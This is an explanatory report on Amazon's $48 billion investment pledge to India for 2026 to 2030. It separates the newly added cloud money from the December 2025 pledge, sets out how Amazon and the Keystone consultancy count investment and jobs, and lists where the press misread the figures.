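# Amazon's $48 billion commitment to India and Narendra Modi's part in it

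## Amazon's businesses in India and what counts as investment

On 25 June 2026 Andy Jassy, the chief executive of the American retail and technology company Amazon, met India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, in New Delhi and said Amazon planned to invest $48 billion in India from 2026 to 2030. Modi welcomed a "record $48 billion investment" the same day, in a post reproduced on his official website (PMINDIA, 2026). The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what Amazon does in India and what it counts as investment.

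### The businesses

The Pioneer's *In most aggressive phase of India expansion, here for long-term wins* (2026) lists Amazon's businesses in India as online shopping, digital payments, cloud computing, video streaming, devices, logistics and services for sellers. Most of the planned spending is for shopping, delivery and cloud computing.

The shopping site, Amazon.in, is a marketplace where independent sellers own the goods and set the prices. Amazon runs the website, often stores and delivers the goods, and charges the sellers fees. Indian law partly explains this arrangement, since it restricts foreign-owned online shops from selling their own stock to consumers. The fees can be large. On a necklace set priced at 999 rupees, one seller's total fees were 324 rupees before Amazon cut them to 100 rupees in 2026.

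Amazon.in opened in 2013 with 100 sellers. By September 2026, Amazon (2026) counted 2 million, up from the 1.7 million it cited in June, when it also claimed more than 100 million customers. These counts may slightly overstate the number of active sellers. In a January 2026 post, Amazon described the 1.7 million as sellers who "have sold on Amazon.in" since 2013, which would include people who tried it once and left.

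Company accounts give a firmer idea of size, but they use Indian units. A lakh is 100,000, a crore is ten million and a lakh crore is a trillion. In April 2026 Amazon equated ₹2,800 crore with $300 million, or about ₹93 to the dollar. At that rate $48 billion is roughly ₹4.5 lakh crore.

Amazon Seller Services, the subsidiary that operates the marketplace, had revenue of ₹30,139 crore in the year to March 2025, about $3.2 billion at the same rate. Its loss shrank to ₹374 crore from ₹3,470 crore the year before, according to The Week's *Amazon Seller Services narrows losses to Rs 374.3 cr in FY25* (2025). Flipkart is Amazon's main Indian rival, and its marketplace company had revenue of ₹20,493 crore in the same year, Peerzada Abrar of Business Standard found in the two companies' filings. These revenues are largely fees, and the goods sold were worth far more. Amazon Pay, the payments subsidiary,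 is doing worse, with a loss that grew to ₹1,148.5 crore in the year to March 2026, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Pay India FY26 net loss widens to ₹1,148.5 crore* (2026).

Amazon came late to quick commerce, the delivery of groceries and other small goods within minutes from small local warehouses. It began a pilot in December 2024. In June 2025 an india.com article, *Masterstroke by Jeff Bezos as Amazon officially enters quick commerce race* (2025), reported the launch of the service, Amazon Now, in three postal districts of Bengaluru. Amazon Now covered just over 60 cities in mid-September 2026. On 1 October, Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Now Expands Ultra-Fast Delivery Service to Over 120 Indian Cities* (2026) put the number at more than 120. Amazon serves them from close to 800 warehouses.

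In September Amazon put Amazon Now's gross sales, meaning the value of the goods ordered, at $1 billion a year, based on the previous three months. Unnamed people quoted in Business Standard's *Amazon Now hits $1 bn annualised gross sales as quick-commerce battle grows* (2026) put orders at about 700,000 a day, averaging ₹540 each, which comes to nearly $1.5 billion a year. Both figures can be right if orders were doubling every quarter, as Amazon says, because the latest daily rate would then be well above the three-month average. The same people said Amazon Now had 10 per cent of quick-commerce orders, so it is still one of the smaller services. Flipkart's quick-commerce service has nearly 1,200 sites in more than 150 cities.

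Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power, storage and AI services to other organisations, and most people who depend on it never deal with it directly. It opened its first Indian data centres in Mumbai in 2016 and added more in Hyderabad in 2022. Amazon says that hundreds of thousands of Indian companies and government agencies use AWS for AI work, including Axis Bank, HDFC Bank and the government's online purchasing site, Government e-Marketplace.

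Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, launched in India in December 2016 and has its creative operations in Mumbai (Amazon, 2026). Amazon calls it the country's largest streaming service "for exclusive originals", a category Amazon chose itself. The June announcement includes neither subscriber numbers nor a separate figure for spending on films and series, so any account of the $48 billion can include only a little about video.

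### Data centres and cloud regions

A data centre is a building that houses servers, the computers that store files and run programs for users elsewhere, along with their power supply, cooling and network links. The building often costs less than the equipment. AI chips are expensive and go out of date within a few years, so the owner has to keep buying equipment long after the building is finished.

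A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area that a cloud company offers to customers as a single location. AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones with separate power supplies, far enough apart that one fire or flood should not stop them all. A bank that stores its records with AWS chooses a region, such as Mumbai, and the records stay there unless the bank moves or copies them.

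Indian customers have several reasons to want an AWS region in India. Since 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, has required payment companies to keep their records of Indian payments in the country. A nearby region also responds faster. A signal takes about a fifth of a second to travel from Mumbai to AWS's oldest region, in Virginia, and back, and these delays add up when a program has to send many requests one after another.

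A government agency may well prefer that Indian courts and police have power over the machines that hold its data. With an American supplier, though, a server in Mumbai gives less protection than it might seem to. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities with the right warrant or order obtain data that an American company controls, wherever the company keeps it. Amazon says its customers control both where their data is stored and who can access it. A customer has a good part of that control if it encrypts its records and keeps the keys to itself, but much less if it relies on location alone.

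### Four ways to count an investment

People usually take a company's investment to mean its spending on lasting assets such as buildings, servers and warehouses, which accountants call capital expenditure. Operating expenditure is the cost of running the business, including wages, rent and electricity. Companies sometimes announce the total of the two as investment.

Two other measures, equity and foreign direct investment (FDI), classify money by where it comes from, regardless of what it buys. Equity is money that a parent company pays into a subsidiary in return for shares. In official statistics, FDI is money that a foreign owner puts into a business it controls or holds a lasting stake in. It includes equity, loans from the parent and any profits that the subsidiary keeps instead of paying out.

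An invented example shows how much these can differ. A foreign retailer builds a warehouse in India for $100 million. To finance it, the parent company buys $50 million of new shares in its Indian subsidiary and lends it $20 million, and an Indian bank lends the remaining $30 million. Wages are $20 million a year, or $100 million over five years, and come out of the warehouse's earnings, leaving no profit.

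| Measure | What it includes | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | The parent's purchase of shares | $50 million |
| FDI | The shares and the parent's loan | $70 million |
| Capital expenditure | The warehouse | $100 million |
| Capital and operating expenditure together | The warehouse and five years of wages | $200 million |

The retailer could therefore truthfully announce an investment of $200 million while the official record of equity showed $50 million. The announced figure also depends on the length of the period. Over ten years, capital expenditure would still be $100 million, but the combined total would reach $300 million.

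Something similar has happened at Amazon's own marketplace company, Amazon Seller Services. Amazon put ₹2,490 crore of new equity into it in the year to March 2024 and none the following year, The Week reported. The company's total expenses still rose by 6 per cent in that second year, to ₹30,866 crore. It no longer needed its parent's money because its operations brought in ₹4,942 crore of cash, about seven times as much as the year before. Counting only new equity would therefore give the false impression that Amazon had stopped investing in its Indian marketplace.

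India's official FDI tables generally attribute money to the country it arrives from. Amazon owns the marketplace company through holding companies in Singapore and Mauritius, so much of what it has invested would appear in the tables as Singaporean or Mauritian.

Amazon seems to define investment broadly in its own totals. In the January 2026 post, it said it had invested $40 billion in India since 2010 "across people, infrastructure, and technology". It said a further $35 billion, promised in December 2025, would strengthen its "growing talent pool" as well as pay for data centres and fulfilment centres, the warehouses where workers store, pack and ship goods. Spending on people is mostly wages, which are mostly operating expenditure. Yet in the same post Amazon called the planned money "long-term capital deployed at scale", which a reader would naturally take to mean buildings and machines.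 The June announcement is no more exact, since its $48 billion is to "expand and support" Amazon's businesses in India, a description that could cover nearly any business cost.

This makes comparisons between companies unreliable. Amazon describes itself as the largest foreign investor in India, and it may be, but the ranking means little unless companies use the same measure. A company that includes payroll in its investment total will tend to outrank one that includes only what it builds.

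### Pledges and contracts

The $48 billion is a pledge, a public statement of what Amazon plans to spend. A pledge is not by itself a contract, so India could not sue Amazon on the strength of the June announcement if the company spent $30 billion instead. Amazon says it "plans to invest". The short note of the meeting on PMINDIA mentions no signed agreement, although Modi writes in his post as if the investment had already happened.

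Amazon's figure of $88 billion for 2010 to 2030 combines the $40 billion it says it has already invested with the $48 billion it intends to invest. Amazon calls the sum its "total commitment in the country since 2010", which blurs the distinction between past spending and future plans.

A pledge still has some value. Parts of it become contracts as the company buys land, orders chips and signs up for electricity, and backing out of those contracts costs money. Before then, the consequences of backing out are mostly political. Amazon sells cloud services to Indian government agencies and runs its marketplace under rules the government can change, so it has good reason not to embarrass a prime minister who has publicly praised its plans.

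Outsiders can check some company pledges more easily than others. In September 2026 Amazon's country manager for India, Samir Kumar, told Business Standard that Amazon Now was on track to reach 100 cities by Diwali, the Hindu festival that fell in early November that year. By 1 October Amazon had announced the service in more than 120 cities, and a customer in any of them could open the app to see whether it was available. Outsiders can't check a five-year total in dollars this way, because they would need to know what Amazon spent each year and which costs it counted.

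## The June 2026 announcement: what adds up to $48 billion

Amazon published two versions of its announcement on 25 June 2026, one on its global site and one on its Indian site. In the global version, Amazon says it announced $35 billion "across all its businesses in India" in 2025 and is adding $13 billion to expand AI and cloud infrastructure, for a total of $48 billion from 2026 to 2030. Amazon's plan to spend more than $21 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure over the same five years appears only in the Indian version.

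Only the $13 billion was new that day. Amazon had announced the other $35 billion the previous December, for warehouses and delivery as well as cloud computing (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The big news agencies mostly reported this correctly. Reuters' *Amazon to invest additional $13 billion in India cloud, AI* (2026), for example, describes the $35 billion as already planned.

The figures are rounded. Both versions give the total as $48 billion in the text and "over $48 billion" in the quotation from Jassy, and the $21 billion is also given as "over" that amount. The rounding could easily leave out a few hundred million dollars, about the size of the $300 million programme for delivery operations and workers' welfare that Amazon mentions in both.

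Amazon also lists targets for 2030 that are not part of the $48 billion. The biggest in dollars is $80 billion of exports, the value of goods that Indian sellers ship abroad with Amazon's help. Amazon doesn't spend that money, and the total includes more than $20 billion of past exports. Amazon also intends to support 3.8 million jobs, a million more than it counts now, yet the global version of the announcement says the investment will "create hundreds of thousands of jobs". Both could be true, since a company can support a job without creating it, but the larger number is clearly less firm. The Next Web's *Amazon to invest an extra $13bn in Indian cloud and AI* (2026) describes targets like these as "easier to announce than to audit".

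### The cloud share

The $48 billion can also be divided between cloud infrastructure and everything else. If $13 billion of new money brings the cloud plan to $21 billion, about $8 billion of December's $35 billion must already have been for cloud infrastructure. That leaves about $27 billion for everything else. Amazon gives neither the $8 billion nor the $27 billion in its June statements, and both come from subtraction.

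| | Pledged in December 2025 | Added in June 2026 | Total for 2026 to 2030 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and cloud infrastructure | about $8 billion | $13 billion | over $21 billion | about $4.2 billion |
| Everything else | about $27 billion | nothing | about $27 billion | about $5.4 billion |
| All of Amazon's Indian businesses | $35 billion | $13 billion | $48 billion | about $9.6 billion |

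The subtraction is valid because the $48 billion includes the $21 billion. Jassy wrote on X that Amazon was investing $48 billion "including $21+ billion in AI and cloud infrastructure". IANS, an Indian news agency, also called the $21 billion "part of the $48 billion total investment" in Prokerala's *Amazon CEO meets PM Modi, announces $48 billion investment in India*. The table doesn't account for any money Amazon moved from one business to another between December and June. Any such move would make the December column slightly wrong but wouldn't affect the totals.

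On these figures, Amazon's plan for cloud infrastructure grew from $8 billion to $21 billion in little more than six months, while its plan for everything else stayed at $27 billion. Cloud's share of the total rose from 23 per cent to 44 per cent. This is easy to miss in Amazon's statements because they describe at length the warehouses and delivery stations it will open in 2026. The money for those has to come from the $27 billion it had already announced.

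Amazon has not said how it will divide that $27 billion among online shopping, delivery, payments, video and devices. Jassy came closest to a breakdown when he said that "a fair amount of our investment is in our marketplace business", as quoted in ANI's *Amazon CEO Meets PM Modi, Announces $48 Billion India Investment Boost* (2026). EcomCrew's *Amazon Commits Another $13 Billion to India*, an article for online sellers, also notes the missing breakdown. Amazon doesn't say whether the $27 billion includes the $300 million programme, which would be about 1 per cent of it.

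The $27 billion may include some AWS costs, so it would be a mistake to treat it as Amazon's retail budget for India. The $21 billion is for AI and cloud "infrastructure", and other AWS costs, such as the pay of its Indian sales staff, could be counted in either figure. The cloud figure is as loosely worded as the total, since it covers "expanding and supporting" the infrastructure, which could include electricity and wages.

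### Five years without a schedule

Spread evenly, $48 billion over five years is $9.6 billion a year, of which about $4.2 billion is for cloud infrastructure. Amazon is unlikely to spend it evenly, because data centres take time to build and most of the cost comes when the servers are installed. Nearly half of the first year had passed when Jassy met Modi, so his phrase "the coming five years" slightly overstates the time left, and the $48 billion includes whatever Amazon had already spent in India since January. ANI's headline gave the period as "the next 4 years", which is too short.

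Amazon has published no year-by-year schedule, so outsiders can't tell whether a slow start would be a delay or what Amazon planned. If, hypothetically, Amazon spent $2 billion on Indian cloud infrastructure in 2026, it would have to average $4.75 billion in each of the next four years to reach $21 billion. The few items in the announcement with a date before 2030 are small ones for 2026, including more than 20 fulfilment centres, over 100 delivery stations and an expansion to 250 rest centres for delivery workers.

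Amazon has not published a binding document that covers the $48 billion. The Next Web's July article *Macron and Modi are winning the AI infrastructure race* credits India with "signed contracts with specific timelines" for its AI projects. That may be true of some other companies in the article, including Google and the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries, but the article names no contract with Amazon. On the day of the announcement, the same outlet had noted that companies tend to revise large pledges of this kind as conditions change.

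Amazon does not appear to have revised either Indian figure between June and early December 2026. Its worldwide spending plan has grown in that time, so the Indian figures are now smaller relative to it.

### Against Amazon's worldwide spending

In February 2026 Amazon expected its total capital expenditure worldwide for the year to be about $200 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Jassy raised this to $220 billion on 30 July because memory chips had become more expensive. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that he repeated the figure at the end of October, and gives the total for 2025 as $128 billion. Most of the money goes on data centres for AI, and some goes on robots and satellites.

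India's average of $4.2 billion a year for cloud infrastructure is about 1.9 per cent of the $220 billion worldwide total. That is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate. The share is smaller if some of the $21 billion is for electricity and wages, which don't count as capital expenditure, and this year's share is smaller if Amazon spends less in India in 2026 than in later years. The share will also shrink if the worldwide total keeps growing and the Indian one does not. Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027, according to 陆 (2026), whose article *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出“吓坏”华尔街* covered the company's October call with investors for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

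The same article gives Amazon's capital expenditure as $75.9 billion for July to September alone, or about $825 million a day. At that pace, Amazon spends the equivalent of its five-year cloud pledge to India in under four weeks. In the July increase, higher memory prices added $20 billion to Amazon's costs for a single year, more than the $13 billion it had promised India a month earlier for the years to 2030. Amazon made the cloud pledge in dollars, so if memory prices stay high, the $21 billion will buy fewer servers than it would have when Amazon drew up the plan.

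In India, $21 billion would pay for a great deal of construction, but the country appears to be a modest part of Amazon's AI building programme. Amazon has made pledges of similar size to other countries. It has raised its planned investment in Spain, which has about a thirtieth of India's population, to €33.7 billion to expand data centres there. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on advertising, wrote that the $48 billion was larger than Amazon's other recent pledges to single countries, but its list includes £40 billion for the United Kingdom over three years. That is $52 billion at $1.30 to the pound, over a shorter period than the Indian pledge.

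It is fair to ask whether Amazon can afford all this. Amazon (2026) reported in its third-quarter results that its operations brought in $168.3 billion of cash in the year to September, but spending on property and equipment left it $42.4 billion short. Its shares fell about 7 per cent after it published the results. If investors lost patience, Amazon might slow its spending, and a pledge without a schedule would be one of the easier commitments to spread over more years.

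For now, though, Amazon is so short of data centres that it has good reason to build the ones it has promised. Its cloud sales grew by 39 per cent in the same quarter, and Jassy had said in July that the company would not have enough capacity for its customers in 2026 and probably not in 2027. It had a backlog of $496 billion in orders, according to Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger*, and was on course to double its 2025 power capacity by the end of 2027. But the shortage is worldwide, and Amazon could install scarce AI chips in Virginia or Spain as easily as in Mumbai.

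### The $88 billion total

Amazon's largest figure, "over $88 billion" for 2010 to 2030, is the $48 billion plus what it says it has already invested. Jassy put that past investment at $40 billion after the meeting, and Amazon had earlier called it "nearly $40 billion". Nearly $40 billion plus $48 billion is slightly less than $88 billion, so the "over" probably reflects rounding in the two amounts added.

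It is less clear whether the $40 billion includes 2025. The new plan starts in 2026, so a total for 2010 to 2030 needs all of 2025 to be in the $40 billion. But Amazon was already using that figure in December, before the year was over. It may have included an estimate for the last few weeks, or it may have stopped at the end of 2024, the year ANI gives for the 2.8 million jobs that Amazon cites alongside its investment total. If it stopped in 2024, neither part includes 2025, and Amazon's real total for the 21 years would be higher than $88 billion, perhaps by several billion dollars. Jassy gave no end date, saying only that Amazon had invested the money "since the year 2010".

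The gap matters most for judging how sharply Amazon is increasing its annual spending. If the $40 billion covers the 16 years to the end of 2025, the average was $2.5 billion a year, and the new plan's annual rate is nearly four times that. If it covers 15 years, the average was about $2.7 billion. Both comparisons overstate the increase, because Amazon.in opened only in 2013 and Amazon probably spent less in the early years. The right comparison is with Amazon's 2025 spending, but neither June statement gives that figure.

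### How the press misread the figures

The most common mistake was to treat all $48 billion as new. Outlook Business' *Global Giants Commit Over $90 Bn Investment in India Amid Geopolitical Uncertainty* lists Amazon's full total among more than $90 billion of "fresh" commitments from recent months. That may be defensible if "recent" goes back to December, but it can lead to double counting. EcomCrew cites a Washington Post analysis that put pledges to India by Amazon, Microsoft and Google since October 2025 at $67.5 billion, including Amazon's $35 billion. Adding June's $13 billion gives $80.5 billion. Adding the full $48 billion instead would count the $35 billion twice and give $115.5 billion.

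Jassy's wording is partly to blame for the confusion. ANI quotes him as saying Amazon would "increase that amount from 35 billion to an incremental USD 48 billion". "Incremental" belongs with the $13 billion increase, or at most means that the $48 billion comes on top of what Amazon had invested before 2026. ANI's headline left out the $35 billion and kept the "incremental USD 48 billion". In the post on PMINDIA, Modi welcomed a "record $48 billion investment" without mentioning the earlier pledge or saying what record he meant. The sum is Amazon's largest pledge to India, but it is well below the $110 billion that Reliance has promised for AI infrastructure over seven years.

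Other articles initially present the whole amount as spending on AI. EcomCrew's headline calls the $48 billion Amazon's "Total AI Investment" in India, although the article underneath also describes warehouses and quick commerce. The Next Web's July article opens with the $48 billion as a prize in a contest for AI data centres, and only further down gives the amount for AI and cloud as $21 billion, less than half of the total.

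This error predates the June announcement. In February 2026, Daily Sabah's *India hosts major AI summit, gathers top tech executives* (2026) said Google, Microsoft and Amazon had committed a combined $68 billion to AI and cloud infrastructure in India. Google had pledged $15 billion and Microsoft $17.5 billion, so the total must include all $35 billion of Amazon's pledge, including the money for warehouses. If it had included only the $8 billion Amazon pledged for cloud, the total would have been about $40 billion. Amazon's June addition raises that to roughly $54 billion, still well below the $68 billion reported in February.

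A few reports misdescribed the type of money involved or when Amazon would spend it. The summary of the Free Press Journal's *Amazon to Invest Additional $13 Billion In India For AI, Cloud Expansion* (2026) described the $88 billion as "total planned investments", although Amazon had already spent some $40 billion of it. Malik (2026), in *Amazon Boosts India Investment*, called the $48 billion a "total capital infusion". Amazon does not use that term, which suggests new equity from the parent company. Its Indian businesses could pay for part of the total from their own earnings. Hsiao (2026), in *Amazon raises India bet to US$48 billion*, used a safer description, "total planned spending across all India businesses".

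Later articles can also make the announcement seem more recent than it was. Jassy and Modi met on 25 June, and Amazon's statements and Modi's post are from the same day. Interest in how Modi and Macron were courting technology companies then led to more articles in July. AI Magazine's *Why Leaders Like Modi & Macron Are Bidding for AI Investment* (2026) reports that Modi met Jassy "last week", which was accurate when it came out but is misleading to anyone who finds it months later. A reader who dates the announcement to July could mistake it for a second pledge on top of June's, or confuse it with the $20 billion that Amazon added to its worldwide budget on 30 July, none of which it publicly set aside for India.

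## The $35 billion pledge of December 2025

Amazon pledged most of the $48 billion on 10 December 2025, at its Smbhav Summit in New Delhi. Smbhav, from the Hindi for "possible", is a yearly conference for small businesses that Amazon started in 2020. Amit Agarwal, the senior vice-president for emerging markets, told the audience that "we will invest another $35 billion by 2030", according to Rediff's *Amazon to invest $35 billion in India by 2030 across businesses* (2025). That was twice what Microsoft had pledged the day before. But Tandon (2025) noted in *Amazon to invest over $35 billion in India on AI, exports* that Microsoft's $17.5 billion was for AI and cloud infrastructure. Only about $8 billion of Amazon's total was for that purpose.

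Agarwal sounded more certain on stage than Amazon did in print, where it wrote that it "plans to invest" the money. Business Today (2025) reported that in a podcast a few hours after the speech, Agarwal said "we estimate that we are going to invest" it. The word "estimate" suggests that Amazon added up what its Indian businesses expected to spend rather than setting aside a fixed sum. Amazon's article about the pledge doesn't mention Modi, though it calls the investments "strategically aligned with India's national priorities".

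Agarwal told Business Today (2025) at the end of December that Amazon had invested the earlier $40 billion between 2010 and 2024. If that is right, the $88 billion total leaves out 2025.

Some of the $35 billion was probably not new even in December. On the day of the announcement, SiliconANGLE couldn't tell whether the plan raised an earlier AWS pledge. Six days before the summit, Amazon (2025) had said it was on track to invest $12.7 billion in Indian cloud and AI infrastructure by 2030, under a plan from 2023. A total for all of Amazon's businesses should include the unspent part of that $12.7 billion. The $8 billion for cloud would match that remainder if AWS had spent about $4.7 billion by the end of 2025.

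### Whether wages count

Amazon's fullest description of the $35 billion came in a January 2026 article by David Zapolsky, who leads its legal and public-policy work. Besides the "growing talent pool", Amazon listed business expansion, fulfilment centres, transport networks, data centres, payments infrastructure and technology, but gave no amounts. When Business Today asked Agarwal for details of the investment, he talked about Amazon's history in India and its targets for 2030, and gave no breakdown either.

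Amazon has not said whether the $35 billion includes wages, but it probably does. Amazon says the earlier $40 billion includes "compensation to employees". It called the $35 billion "additional" to that money, and in June 2026 it added past and planned spending together to reach $88 billion. That sum makes sense only if both parts use the same definition of investment.

Amazon has also counted at least some running costs towards the new pledge. In April 2026 it described its $300 million programme for delivery operations and workers' welfare as part of the $35 billion plan, though it did not repeat this in June. The programme pays for warehouses and delivery stations, but also for medical insurance, health check-ups and scholarships for workers' children.

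Amazon usually counts this way. According to its *AWS’s long-term commitment in India to reach 1,36,500 crores*, the $3.7 billion it had invested in its Mumbai cloud region by 2022 included both capital and operating expenditure. In the United States, Amazon counts infrastructure and employees' pay together, and on that basis it has invested more than $30 billion in Massachusetts since 2010. That is not far below its total for India, which has about 200 times as many people. High American salaries presumably explain a good part of the Massachusetts total.

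The phrase "talent pool" is weaker evidence, since it could refer to training. But wages could be a large part of the total. Amazon has just over 120,000 employees in India. If their pay averaged $10,000 a year, which is only an assumption, it would come to $6 billion over five years, or 17 per cent of the $35 billion. At $20,000 it would be $12 billion, or 34 per cent. The true average is hard to guess because the workforce includes both warehouse staff and software engineers.

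Many of those engineers work on products for Amazon's customers worldwide. Their salaries bring money into Hyderabad and Bengaluru, and a government has good reason to want that. But the salaries are not spending on Amazon's Indian shops or data centres, and Amazon would have to pay most of them even without the pledge.

### The Keystone study

The $40 billion figure comes from a study by Keystone Strategy, an American economics consultancy, which Amazon released at the same summit. Zapolsky called Keystone "independent". Amazon doesn't own the consultancy, but it commissioned the study, as TechInformed reported. Keystone names Amazon as the client in *Amazon's Economic Impact*, a page about this line of work, and says the two companies update the analysis together every year.

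Keystone's main findings for India were:

- Amazon had invested nearly $40 billion since 2010, including employees' pay.
- It supported about 2.8 million jobs in 2024.
- It had enabled $20 billion of exports in total.
- It had "digitised" more than 12 million small businesses.

Amazon (2024) had already announced the last of these figures, the 12 million, at the previous year's summit, so Keystone may have taken the number from its client. "Digitised" is also a loose term. Amazon counted only 1.7 million sellers on its Indian site, so most of the 12 million must be businesses of some other kind, perhaps shops that accept Amazon Pay.

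Keystone has published little about how it did the Indian study. It links to detailed results for the United States and Europe, but for India it links to Amazon's own article, which doesn't explain the method. An earlier article, Georgia CEO's *Amazon Says it has Brought 34,000 Jobs to Georgia Through Investments* (2024), noted that Amazon had not provided the method behind its figures for that state, only a line crediting Keystone.

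Keystone describes its general approach, which is to calculate multipliers from national input-output data, tables that show how much each industry buys from every other. A multiplier is the total activity in the economy for each dollar of initial spending. Keystone follows RIMS II, a system that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis designed to estimate the effects of spending on American regions.

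### How spending becomes 2.8 million jobs

Amazon's total combines direct, indirect, induced and seasonal jobs. Direct jobs are Amazon's own. Indirect jobs are at its suppliers, such as a company that makes cardboard boxes, and at the suppliers' suppliers. Induced jobs exist because all these workers spend their wages, for instance at a grocer's near the box factory. Seasonal jobs are temporary, mostly for the autumn festivals, and may be at Amazon or at a supplier. Amazon announced more than 150,000 seasonal jobs in August 2025 (Amazon, 2025).

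An invented example shows the arithmetic. Amazon buys $100 million of packaging in India. The packaging companies spend 40 cents of each dollar they receive on Indian supplies, and their suppliers do the same, and so on. Total sales are then

$100 million × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = $100 million ÷ (1 − 0.4) = $167 million.

If workers at all these companies also spend 20 cents of each dollar of sales in Indian shops, and this money circulates in the same way, the total becomes $100 million ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $250 million. At one job per $10,000 of sales, Amazon's order would support 25,000 jobs, about 16,700 of them indirect and 8,300 induced.

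A real model does this for every industry at once. Economists write the result as (I − A)⁻¹d, where d is the initial spending in each industry, A is the table of what industries buy from one another, and I is the identity matrix, the equivalent of the 1 in the example.

The number of induced jobs depends heavily on the assumptions. If workers spent 30 cents of each dollar instead of 20, total sales would rise to $333 million and the number of induced jobs would double. Outsiders can't judge whether the estimate of 2.8 million is cautious or generous without Keystone's multipliers for India, which neither company's announcement includes.

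Amazon's 120,000 employees are about 4 per cent of the 2.8 million jobs. Adding 150,000 seasonal jobs still leaves more than 2.5 million, which must be mostly at other companies. The model estimates many of them from spending, without an individual count.

The change in Amazon's job figures is a good reason for caution. In December 2024 it claimed nearly 1.4 million "direct and indirect" jobs in India. A year later, Keystone put the 2024 figure at 2.8 million "direct, indirect, induced and seasonal" jobs. Since both figures are for the same year, most of the difference must come from the wider definition or a change of method. The *Economic Growth* page on Amazon's Indian site gives both numbers without explaining the difference.

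Amazon had pledged to create 2 million direct and indirect jobs by 2025. It says it exceeded that goal, citing the 2.8 million figure, which also includes induced jobs. The last figure it published under the original definition was 1.4 million.

The study still gives a reasonable idea of how much activity in India has some connection with Amazon, and repeating it with the same method could show whether that activity was growing. Keystone says it works from company financials, so the payroll and spending figures behind the estimate may well be accurate.

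Keystone's method can't show how many more jobs India has because of Amazon, since its multipliers add up the jobs on Amazon's side without subtracting any lost at local shops and their suppliers. If a family buys a pressure cooker on Amazon.in, for example, the local shop loses the sale. VISTA Today's *Report Touts Amazon’s Positive Economic Contributions in PA* (2021) made this criticism of an earlier Keystone study of Pennsylvania, which left out the effect on physical shops. The omission probably matters more in India, where small shops still make most retail sales. The method also assumes that suppliers can always find more workers and materials, but a new data centre may hire electricians who already had jobs.

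### Whether the pledge is an increase

Spread evenly, the $35 billion comes to $7 billion a year, up from an average of about $2.7 billion from 2010 to 2024. But the early years lower that average, and Amazon has not published a yearly figure for India using this definition.

Keystone's European results show that a long average can be misleading. Keystone found that Amazon had invested more than €320 billion in Europe since 2010, including €55 billion, or about 17 per cent, in 2024 alone. If India had followed the same pattern, Amazon would have invested about $6.9 billion there in 2024, and the December pledge would have required little increase in annual investment.

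India may not have followed that pattern, and spending on one continent is weak evidence of spending in a country elsewhere. But the jobs target suggests the same thing. Amazon expects to support 36 per cent more jobs in 2030 than in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with annual spending 2.6 times as high as before in a model that calculates jobs from spending. Rising wages would explain part of the gap, as would spending on imported servers, which supports few jobs in India. Amazon's spending in 2024 could also have been far above $2.7 billion already, which would help explain the gap.

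### "Largest foreign investor"

Since the December summit, Amazon has called itself the largest foreign investor in India. In December, a footnote attributed the claim to the Keystone report, "per publicly available data". In June 2026, Amazon's Indian and global statements both repeated the claim without the footnote.

The qualification matters because Keystone's total for Amazon includes 15 years of pay, and most foreign companies have never announced what they have paid their Indian staff since 2010. Neither Amazon nor Keystone has said which companies Keystone compared or whether it counted their wages.

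If wages count, Amazon has serious rivals. Accenture and Cognizant, two foreign IT services companies, have each employed more than 200,000 people in India, well above Amazon's 120,000. At an assumed average annual wage of $15,000, 200,000 employees would cost $3 billion a year, or $40 billion in a little over 13 years. Both companies had fewer staff in 2010, so this doesn't prove that either has overtaken Amazon, but it does show that the ranking isn't obvious.

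Ranking companies by foreign direct investment (FDI) would give a different order again. The roughly $16 billion Walmart paid for most of Flipkart in 2018 counts as FDI, although most of it went to Flipkart's previous shareholders rather than into building anything. Amazon's wages count only if they are paid with money from abroad. India received $81.04 billion of gross FDI in the year to March 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Riding high on tech FDI* (2025). Amazon's average of $2.7 billion a year would be about 3 per cent of that even if every dollar qualified. A company could still rank first with 3 per cent, so the small share doesn't refute the claim.

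Amazon may be the largest, but what it and Keystone have published shows only that $40 billion is a very large total under a broad definition.

### The targets for 2030

Amazon attached four targets to the December pledge, and only the one for jobs was new that day.

| Target for 2030 | When Amazon announced it | Latest figure from Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Support 3.8 million jobs | 10 December 2025 | 2.8 million in 2024 |
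| Enable $80 billion of exports in total | 10 December 2024 | more than $20 billion |
| Bring the benefits of AI to 15 million small businesses | by 4 December 2025 | none |
| Give 4 million government-school pupils AI education | by 4 December 2025 | 3.5 million students in its wider school programme |

In June 2026 Amazon repeated all four targets without raising any of them, although it had increased the planned investment by $13 billion, or 37 per cent. The unchanged export target is understandable, since data centres don't export goods. The unchanged jobs target is more surprising, because Amazon also said in June that its investment would create hundreds of thousands of jobs. Either the target already allowed for the extra data centres, or they add too few jobs to change it.

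The export target was a year old when Agarwal presented it. The press release printed in Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon to Invest More Than $35B in India Through 2030* said the company had "now set a goal" of $80 billion, but Amazon had announced it at the 2024 summit. Amazon described the increase as fourfold both times, first relative to its previous target of $20 billion and then relative to the $20 billion it had achieved by 2025.

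To reach $80 billion, Amazon needs another $60 billion of exports in five years, or $12 billion a year. Its running total rose from nearly $13 billion to $20 billion between the 2024 and 2025 summits, so it would have to add exports about 70 per cent faster. In 2024 Amazon said the target would include Indian goods that it buys itself to sell abroad, but Zapolsky attributed the $20 billion to independent sellers in its export programme. If the target is broader than the $20 billion figure, part of the growth could come from purchases that Amazon previously left out.

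The target for small businesses is the vaguest. Amazon already offers its sellers AI tools that write product listings and make advertisements. It has not said how much use of them counts as a benefit, so it would be hard for Amazon to miss the target or for anyone else to check it.

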